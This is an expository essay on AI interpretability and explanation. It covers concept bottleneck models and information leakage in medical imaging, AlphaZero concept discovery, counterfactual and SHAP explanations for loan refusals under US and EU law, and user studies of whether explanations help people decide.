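TCAV hopes to find the doctor's concepts in a network that never had to learn them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a group that included Kim, took the other route and made the network use them. A concept bottleneck model works in two stages:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The first stage, $g$, uses the image $x$ to predict a value for each concept that experts have chosen. The second stage, $f$, makes the final prediction $\hat{y}$ from those values alone.

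The medical task was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale. Radiologists had labelled the training images for ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 of a grade, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On a second task, naming bird species in photographs, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%.

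Koh and colleagues also searched the ordinary knee network for the same ten concepts with linear classifiers, much as TCAV does. The recovered values had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' labels, compared with 0.84 in the bottleneck models. The ordinary network graded arthritis about as well as the bottleneck models did, but it didn't represent the radiologists' concepts as clearly. This is a concern when testing a finished network for a clinical concept, because the direction the test finds may match the concept only loosely.

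If the bottleneck model mistakes a flaw in the image for a bone spur, a radiologist who notices can correct that value, and the second stage will produce a new grade. She can also change the value to see what the model would have predicted without the spur. In a simulation, replacing two of the predicted concepts with the radiologists' labels reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The simulation took its corrections from labels already in the data, so the result assumes an expert who is available for every image and agrees with the labels.

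When the expert corrects a fact about one patient in this way, the rule that turns facts into a grade does not change. In the knee model, that rule is a small three-layer neural network, so she cannot simply read off how much a bone spur counts or change it, as she could in a GAM. Koh and colleagues tried replacing the network with a weighted sum. The model was about as accurate as before, but corrections improved it less, and the researchers could not explain why.

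Knee arthritis is also a convenient disease for this method, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. For other diseases, the experts' list may omit something important that is visible in the image. Giving the second stage the image as well can supply what is missing, but then correcting a concept may not work, because the model can still get the uncorrected version from the image.

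### Concepts that carry hidden information

Even without such a side channel, information can get around the bottleneck through the concept values themselves, which researchers call leakage. The first stage usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, rather than a yes or no. For example, a model might give bone spurs a value of 0.81 when the joint space is also narrow and 0.80 when it is not. A radiologist would read both values as "there is a bone spur", but the second stage could learn to use the difference. A grade that seemed to be based on the spur would then actually be based on the joint space. If the radiologist changed the value to 1, she would unknowingly erase the hidden information about the joint space too.

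*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which credits the discovery to two papers from 2021, defines two forms of it. A predicted concept may contain information about other concepts beyond what the true labels contain, as in the example. Or it may say more about the final answer than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

$I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's prediction of it, and $Y$ is the answer the model is supposed to give.

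*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly lower the model's accuracy. It may well raise accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. The paper tests for leakage using concepts that have little to do with the answer. If the model's versions of those concepts predict the answer better than the true versions do, they contain leaked information.

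A low leakage score does not prove that a model is honest about its concepts, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found scores for leakage about the final answer of 0.052 for the original bottleneck model and up to 0.108 for later variants. One design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. (These figures come from a single training run.)

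Some common checks cannot detect leaked information in the concept values. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) tests an ultrasound model by setting its more confident concept values to zero. In the harshest version of the test, the AUC for diagnosis fell from 0.867 to 0.702, so the model does depend on those values, but it would also depend on them if they carried leaked information. Two radiologists agreed that the highlighted regions in the images matched the intended concepts. This gives some reassurance about which parts of the image the model uses, but a heat map cannot show what else the concept values encode.

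### What corrections achieve in recent medical models

Most recent studies still simulate the expert, and the benefit of correcting concepts varies a lot. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a study of cancer images, correcting the concepts the model got wrong raised the AUC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper acknowledges that its simulated clinician knows in advance which concepts are wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) used concept corrections to debug models for ultrasound and chest X-rays, raising accuracy from 57% to 59% in one comparison.

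Corrections can also do harm. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that judges from brain scans how a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is responding to treatment. Correcting the model's most useful concepts first worked well, but correcting more than two in random order made the results worse than correcting none. The concepts depend on each other, so if someone corrects a tumour's size but not the percentage by which it has grown, the model receives contradictory information. A busy doctor who corrects only the mistakes she notices might cause this problem.

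A doctor might leave most of the model's mistakes alone. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), real participants could change the concepts, and their odds of doing so were about five times higher when the model had made a mistake. But the fitted odds suggest that a typical participant changed the concepts in only about one in eight trials with a mistake, or about one in three after leaving out people who never used the feature. The simulations assume that somebody corrects every mistake they select, so they probably overstate what corrections would achieve in a clinic.

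### When the model knows something experts do not

All these methods treat the expert's concepts as the standard. That makes sense for a network that confuses mild and moderate eye disease, but less sense for a system better than any expert. Kim's favourite example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators found the move very strange, but AlphaGo won the game. A test for concepts that Go players already had might have found none that explained the move.

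*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game. So a machine can discover on its own at least some of what people have worked out about chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), including Kim, explain in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* how they found the new concepts that they taught to grandmasters.

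Their method runs almost in the opposite direction to TCAV, which begins with somebody's examples and finds a vector for them. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it looks ahead along many possible sequences of play and prefers one of them. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept makes the preferred sequence better, and searched for a vector $v$ that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

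at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ are the network's activations in the preferred sequence and $z_t^{-}$ those in a worse one. (If the preferred sequence works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.) Only then did they collect positions that fit the vector, to serve as examples of a concept that had no name.

Most vectors found like this are useless or already familiar. To remove the useless ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, the student, on example positions for each concept. They kept only the concepts whose examples helped the student more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. To remove the familiar ones, they then discarded 27.1% of the rest because patterns in grandmasters' games could account for them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

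The four grandmasters who studied the remaining concepts had all held world championship titles. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred play, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing its play, and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The player who improved most went from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the one who improved least went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

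The study may not show that the grandmasters learned these specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to that. A control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions could have helped to settle this, but the study made that comparison only for the student network. The 2023 version of the paper also reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the later puzzles and then chose a different one. The study counted these answers as mistakes, so the totals may understate how much the players understood.

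One of the concepts involved provoking a small weakness near the opponent's king, which could later make it worthwhile to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces. A grandmaster called another plan from the same concept "not natural". Schut and colleagues try to describe the concept in terms of weaknesses and the placement of pieces, but they warn that their description may not capture the whole idea. The players learned from examples and may have learned something that neither they nor the researchers could define.

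Chess has a fairly good way to tell a discovery from a mistake. We can measure how well AlphaZero plays, so a strange move from it is worth taking seriously. Medicine rarely has such a clear test. A hospital that taught its doctors whatever an accurate model had learned could end up teaching them that asthma protects pneumonia patients.

### New words for machine concepts

The chess study didn't need to name its concepts because grandmasters are used to learning from positions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will usually need new words, both for machine concepts they want to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. For example, OpenAI found a unit in a network that roughly tracked whether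 a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a new word would have reminded researchers that the unit probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. A CAV that a doctor has labelled "microaneurysm" may also differ from what doctors mean by that word.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description in ordinary words could often be enough, but they compare using one to having to describe a house each time instead of saying "house". A short word is also easier to combine with others. They think a system that surpasses us will have more concepts we lack. In their view, improvement led machines to share our concepts only while machines were catching up with people.

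As a demonstration, researchers added new words to Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers trained only each new word's embedding, using pairs of better and worse answers to requests containing that word. A user who avoids the new words therefore gets exactly the same model as before.

Researchers taught Gemma a new word for keeping to a requested length. In their test, the ordinary model never met requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, but with the new word it did so much more often. A second new word stood for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number between 1 and 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, and after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found the right one, whereas random guessing reaches 69% after ten. Gemma's guesses became much more varied with the second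 word.

These two experiments taught human concepts to the model, which is useful for controlling it but does not help anyone understand it. Only the third went in the other direction, from the model to people. Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a word to stand for what it rated highly. On average, Gemma rated answers to requests for something extremely "good" in this sense 3.8, and answers to requests for the opposite 3.2. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4.

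To find out what the word meant, the researchers read some of the answers. They noticed that a tiramisu recipe was effusive and used rich language, and that the answers Gemma rated lowest were often refusals to help. This is a small but real discovery about the model. But they explained it in existing English words, so the experiment does not show that people need a new vocabulary to understand what a machine has learned.

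## Giving reasons to a refused loan applicant

Radiologists and eye specialists can test a network for the concepts they use by running it on hundreds of images. A refused loan applicant usually sees nothing of the model and gets a letter about a single decision. To write that letter, the bank has to turn a score into reasons, and there is more than one accurate way to do that, even for a very simple model.

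Suppose a lender scores applicants by this rule, with annual income in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 10:

$$s = \frac{\text{income}}{2} - 10 \times \text{missed payments}$$

An applicant with an income of 36 and one missed payment scores 18 - 10 = 8, so the lender refuses her. This rule is transparent, but the lender still has to decide what to tell her.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues wrote *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) for a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions. What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

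The second question is the easiest to answer here. An income of 40 would have raised her score to 10, and without the missed payment she would have scored 18, so either change would have got her the loan. The answer to the third question depends on which case hers is compared with. A neighbour who also earns 36 but has never missed a payment gets a loan, so the missed payment seems to explain her refusal. Another neighbour has also missed one payment but earns 42 and scores 11, so her income seems to explain it. The working group asks about similar cases because a bank should not give income more weight in one case than in another. This lender cannot do that, because it adds half a point for every thousand of any applicant's income, but a loan officer or a more complex model might.

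The first question is hard to answer because a factor is only large or small in comparison with something, and the rule does not specify what that should be.

A local explanation covers one decision rather than the model's behaviour in general. One person's refusal may come from her payment history and another's from his income, so two local explanations can differ without contradicting each other. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also want explanations to have counterfactual faithfulness, meaning that the model behaves as the explanation implies when the facts change. If a lender tells an applicant that she was refused because of her income, and her income then rises, she can reasonably expect to get the loan. They expect an explanation to hold only for similar cases, so one about an elderly, frail patient need not hold for a young patient with cancer.

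An explanation can describe a model accurately near one case and still mislead the person who acts on it. Suppose the lender stops giving points for income above 38. At an income of 36, another thousand still adds half a point, so it is true that a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score. But with one missed payment she can never score more than 9, so if she takes a second job because of the letter, the lender will refuse her again.

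Testing for either property doesn't require looking inside the model. To find out whether race affected a decision, a lender can change only the race in the application and run the model again. This also protects trade secrets, since the model's contents stay private. But the test works only if race is one of the inputs, and a model can infer a missing characteristic from other data, such as shopping patterns. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that lenders need to collect sensitive information to check that their models are not using it. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending.

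### Which change the letter should mention

Under the original rule, the lender can truthfully write that an income of 40 would have been enough, or that a clean payment record would have been. Each is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations for all automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it with an income of £45,000.

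An explanation can help a refused loan applicant understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. These purposes can call for different reasons. Suppose the lender could cite either a missed payment on her record or the income she would have needed. If the record is wrong, she needs to hear about the missed payment so that she can contest it. If the record is right, she cannot undo the missed payment, but the income figure at least gives her something to aim for. A lender that wants to encourage punctual payment might mention the missed payment anyway.

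People who agree on what the model would do in each case can still disagree about which sentence to send, so the choice is a value judgement. Here the lender could avoid choosing by sending both. But with 50 inputs, there may be hundreds of combinations of changes that would have led to approval, and somebody has to choose a few to send.

Wachter and colleagues let a computer search for the smallest change that would produce the desired result:

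$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \left(f_w(x') - y'\right)^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

Here $x_i$ is the real application, $x'$ is an altered copy, $f_w$ is the model with fixed weights $w$, and $y'$ is the result the applicant wanted. The first part of the formula penalises a copy that misses this result, and $d$ measures how far the copy is from the real application. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the first part counts, and the computer keeps raising it until the model's result for the copy is close enough to $y'$.

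Everything then depends on how $d$ compares a change in income with a change in missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

which divides the change in each input $k$ by its median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how far a typical person is from the median. Changing an input that varies a lot between people therefore counts as a small step. Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 1 for missed payments. Raising the applicant's income by 4 then counts as 0.4 and removing her missed payment counts as 1, so the search recommends the higher income. If the lender's customers all earned similar amounts and the MAD for income was only 2, the same raise would count as 2, and the search would name the missed payment instead. The applicant would get a different explanation because of what other people earn, although her application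 and the lender's rule had not changed.

Whoever chooses the distance measure for the search is still making a value judgement, perhaps without noticing. Wachter and colleagues call their formula a sensible first choice that people should adapt to the task. They also think that several varied counterfactuals will often be more useful than the closest one, and that the selection should consider what the person can change.

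Their experiment shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race, then asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28. With an ordinary squared distance, the search changed the student's race to white, the test score to 28.9 and the grade average to 5.3, which is above the usual maximum of 4. With the MAD distance, it changed the race to white and the test score to 33.5, and left the grade average unchanged.

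Either answer is evidence that the network used race. But the final explanations for white students never mentioned race, although the same network produced their predictions. So a refused applicant whose letter does not mention race cannot conclude that race played no part. Wachter and colleagues think that statistics on many decisions reveal systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions.

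A counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays the same. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job will have spent less time in her current job, and a lender may count that against her. Wachter and colleagues knowingly leave out such connections, because an accurate model of cause and effect would be hard to build and harder to explain to the public. Their explanations also describe the current model, which the lender may have replaced by the time she applies again.

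### Estimating the reasons of a complex model

A lender that uses a neural network has to estimate how much each factor counted, because it cannot read this off the model as it could from the invented rule. LIME and SHAP are two common methods for making the estimate. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes both and rejects them.

In their example for LIME, a model has refused Steve a loan. LIME sends the model many slightly altered copies of Steve's application and records the results. It then fits a weighted sum of the details in the application to these results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The weights on those details are the explanation, and might show that Steve's debts lowered his score more than his income did.

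SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint cost or gain fairly among the people who produced it. Babic and colleagues explain them with a shared taxi. If Alice orders it, her ride costs $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob, who has a worse customer rating, orders it, his ride costs $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. Alice's Shapley value is the average of what she adds in the two cases, (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50, and Bob's is (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50.

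In SHAP, a model's inputs take the place of the passengers. The refused applicant can be compared with somebody who earns 40 and has missed no payments, whom the original rule approves. If this person's income falls to 36, the rule still approves the loan, and adding a missed payment then leads to a refusal. If the missed payment comes first, the score falls to exactly 10, which is still enough for approval, and the lower income then leads to the refusal. Each factor tips the decision in one of the two orders, so each gets half the responsibility. A model with many inputs has too many orders to try, so SHAP approximates the average across them.

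Babic and colleagues object that both methods only rationalise single cases. LIME would give another applicant, Stacey, different weights from Steve's, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere. Steve expected a motivating reason (the consideration that moved the decision-maker), but LIME's weights belong to a separate model that did not make the decision. He does not get a normative reason (a consideration that counts in favour of refusing him) either, because fitting a line to a model's outputs involves no moral reasoning. Babic and colleagues would rather have lenders justify their decisions than explain them this way, and warn that people who discover that an explanation was unfaithful will trust the system even less.

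The difference between Steve's weights and Stacey's is the weaker part of this objection. If a lender ignores income above 38, another thousand matters to someone who earns 36 but not to someone who earns 60. An explanation that gave income the same weight for both would be wrong.

The best defence of such methods is that people can test them, which is not true of most rationalisations. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat the explanation as a separate system that makes its own predictions. Anyone with access to both systems can make small changes to an application, count how often the two still agree, and identify the applicants for whom they don't. A regulator could require agreement in a certain share of cases. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also argue that the law mostly requires an explanation of how a factor affected the outcome. The model's behaviour can show this without anyone tracing every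 calculation, just as people can explain a human decision without tracing signals between neurons.

This is a good defence of explanations that have passed such a test, but not of LIME weights that a lender sends out unchecked. Passing also shows only that the explanation works near Steve's case. Before telling him that a certain income would have been enough, the lender should put that income into the real model and see whether he is approved. If so, the statement is true of the model, whichever method suggested it. American law requires lenders to provide a ranking of the main factors, or something close to it. Such a ranking can't be checked as simply, because it depends on whom the applicant is compared with.

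### What an American refusal letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate, and Regulation B sets out how they must comply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the regulation with an official interpretation. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses a consumer must either give specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. A statement that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

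The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter has to mention it, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. A lender embarrassed by such a reason may change its model, as some do, but may not replace the reason in the letter with one that sounds more sensible.

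But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that hers was too short. The invented lender could therefore write "income" without saying that 40 would have been enough. An American lender's letter has to cover only the first of the working group's three questions. The bureau also thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

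The interpretation accepts two ways of choosing the reasons for a low score, as well as any method with substantially similar results. Both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for people who only just qualified, and the other uses the average for all applicants. These can give opposite answers. Suppose the invented lender's figures are as follows:

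| | Points for income | Points for missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 18 | -10 |
| Average of those who just qualified | 15 | -4 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | -12 |

Compared with people who just qualified, she did better on income but 6 points worse on missed payments, so the letter would cite the missed payment. Compared with all applicants, she was 12 points behind on income and slightly ahead on missed payments, so the letter would cite her income. SHAP's results would also depend on the comparison group, because this rule adds its two parts together and SHAP would produce the same differences for the same groups. A careful lender would list both reasons, since improving on either would have got her the loan and the interpretation also forbids leaving out any principal reason.

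These methods suit a scorecard that awards separate points for each factor, which a neural network does not do. It is harder to say whether a SHAP estimate "accurately describes" the factors in a network's decision, and the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered refusals that use complex algorithms, and a second circular, 2023-03, covered the sample forms that lenders use for their letters. In the second, the bureau warned lenders that they must disclose the actual factors even when an algorithm relied on data that would surprise consumers, according to an excerpt on Compliance Alliance, a trade site for banks. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

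Despite the withdrawal, the regulation still requires specific reasons, and the official interpretation still requires accurate ones. Neither contains an exception for models that are hard to understand. But lenders no longer have the bureau's explanation of how these rules apply to complex models, and applicants can no longer cite it.

In 2026, the CFPB changed a different part of Regulation B. Its *12 CFR Part 1002* removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act does not make lenders liable for disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. The 2026 document's summary mentions no change to refusal letters. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress, says the change takes effect on July 21, 2026. The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* confirms that no court delayed it, though advocacy organisations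 are suing to overturn it.

The letters cannot make up for the loss of that test. An applicant may learn that her rental history counted against her, but only a comparison of many decisions would show that rental histories count against one group more than another. Her rights also depend on where the record came from, according to PYMNTS. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to disclose that it used information from a source other than the applicant or its own files. Telling her that it consulted a credit report does not count as giving reasons for the refusal.

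### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that this was not a binding right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, which has no legal force. They proposed counterfactuals partly as something companies could provide voluntarily.

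The EU's Court of Justice has since decided that the right exists. In Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that such a customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

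This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed. The invented applicant could be told that an income of 40 or a clean payment record would have changed the decision. An American lender may leave this out. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

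The right covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. But a lender cannot necessarily avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions made using high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision seriously affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from whoever used the system. The right applies even when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output, but only where other EU law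 does not already provide one.

It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties are in the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is among the remedies in a later chapter, so on a literal reading the postponement does not seem to cover it. A lender could reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also in the third chapter, so no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. For now, an applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR.

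Regulation B is the only one of these laws that treats human and automated refusals alike. If a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons must come from the parts of the application that the officer reviewed. If the application passes a model's scoring but the officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model considered the same factors. If the score is borderline and the officer then rejects the application, the reasons must come from both stages. The two European rights apply only when a machine is used.

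## Whether people without technical training can use explanations

A refused applicant may get a letter that explains the decision accurately and specifically, and still be unable to use it. People might use an explanation to predict what the model will do in another case, notice when it is wrong, make a better decision with its help, or contest a decision about themselves. Researchers can test these uses separately, and an explanation that helps with one may not help with the others.

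People without training in machine learning may be experts in other fields. In her IAS abstract, Kim counts medical experts among the lay people she wants to help, so experiments with hospital clinicians matter here as much as experiments with the general public.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments. Some people were told that the model used only two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others that it used eight. The model was a black box to half of them. The other half could see how it calculated its prediction, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each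 square foot.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for 12 more, saw the real prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-input calculation were best at guessing the predictions, both in this experiment and when 750 other people did the task with prices cut to typical American levels. The eight-input model was a weighted sum, which is very simple by the standards of machine learning, but people who could see its calculation were the worst at guessing in both experiments, behind even those who had a black box.

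Being able to predict the model did not make people rely on it more. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it. But people with the readable two-input model departed from its predictions as much as people with the eight-input black box did from theirs, even though in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in the readable model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

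Shorter explanations also don't seem to help people choose between models. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of inputs in an explanation affected people's ability to pick the more accurate model.

### Noticing a mistake

The last two apartments in the test had odd layouts. The researchers had invented one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction. People who could see the calculation had the information they needed to spot this, but they corrected the prediction less than people with a black box did. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model estimated its price best, and people who could see the calculation did worst.

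In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ is the revised one, and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and changes her estimate to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. People gave the readable two-input model and the eight-input black box about the same weight. They also gave the black box about the same weight when the researchers labelled it a human expert.

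This time, people who could see the calculation were no worse at correcting the mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers had distracted people in the earlier experiments from the apartment. Those participants had also guessed the model's prediction just before estimating the price themselves. People who could see the calculation guessed the model's inflated figure fairly well and may then have stayed close to it. People with a black-box model wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower, which may have led them to a more sensible price.

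The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the first part of this account by showing some participants a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the calculation again corrected the model less than people with a black box, but with it there was no significant difference between the two groups.

These participants were not property experts, and clinicians might do better with a medical model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a trial that the medical journal JAMA published in 2023. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without a model as a baseline.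 AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) adds that the clinicians worked at hospitals in 13 states and were randomly assigned to see six predictions with or without explanations.

Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that these predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3% from the baseline, and that explanations did not reduce the harm. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the explanations explicitly highlighted that a model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

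The clinicians probably had the medical knowledge to see that this was irrelevant. They may not have realised what the highlighting implied about the model, or they may have paid more attention to the diagnosis than to the reasons for it. The trial used written cases, so it does not show how often clinicians would make the same mistake with a patient in front of them.

### Making a better decision

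Jabbour's trial also found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. But they saw no predictions in the baseline cases, so this figure does not show how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

One study measured the effect of a model's predictions separately from the effect of its explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first on their own, then with the model's predictions, and finally with saliency maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps. The second increase was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it, since the maps always came last.

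The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. Even some of these measured opinions rather than decisions. In one, 97 clinicians said they found heat maps understandable and trusted them, but this does not show that heat maps would help them diagnose patients more accurately. In another, 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactual images higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction than two other kinds of explanation, including LIME. However, people might also give high ratings to a fluent explanation of a wrong answer.

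Some studies have found that explanations improve decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports such a result, but its participants saw only correct advice. Anything that made them more likely to agree with that advice, such as a reassuring tone, could have improved their accuracy.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of lay people reading radiology reports, is stronger evidence because it included wrong predictions. It found that when both the participants and the model had been wrong, seeing the explanation for the model's wrong answer moved people towards the right one. The paper suggests that explanations can lead people to reflect on their own decisions. An unconvincing explanation can therefore help people if they read it critically.

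### Why a convincing explanation can make decisions worse

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and one of them is right each time. The model is right in a share $p$ of these cases. The doctor accepts a share $a$ of the model's right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. Her final answer is then right in this share of cases:

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

An explanation that helps her judge the model raises $a$ and lowers $b$. One that is merely convincing raises both. If it raises both by the same amount $d$, the share of cases she gets right changes by

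$$d\,(2p-1)$$

This is an improvement only if the model is right in more than half of their disagreements.

For example, she might accept half of the model's answers without explanations and 80% with them, whether or not the answers are right. If the model is right about 60 of the 100 patients, explanations raise her number of right answers from 50 to 56. If the model is biased and right about only 30, explanations lower it from 50 to 38.

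In the strep throat study $p$ was 1, so persuasion could only help. To test whether an explanation helps people judge a model, researchers have to include wrong predictions and measure separately how often people accept the right and wrong ones. They can't rely on people's confidence, because in Kim's own test of saliency maps people were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

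The apartment experiments suggest that an explanation can do harm without being persuasive. Seeing the calculation did not make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where that would have helped them, but it did make them less likely to correct the model on unusual ones.

### Whether the format is to blame

Defenders of explanations can reply that these results count against particular formats and tasks, not against the aim of making models understandable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take a similar view, suggesting that the calculation be hidden until the user asks for it rather than that transparency be given up.

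Their experiments partly support this reply. A readable model helped people predict its output when it had two inputs, but not when it had eight. Seeing the calculation did no measurable harm when people had looked at the apartment first or when a message pointed out its odd layout.

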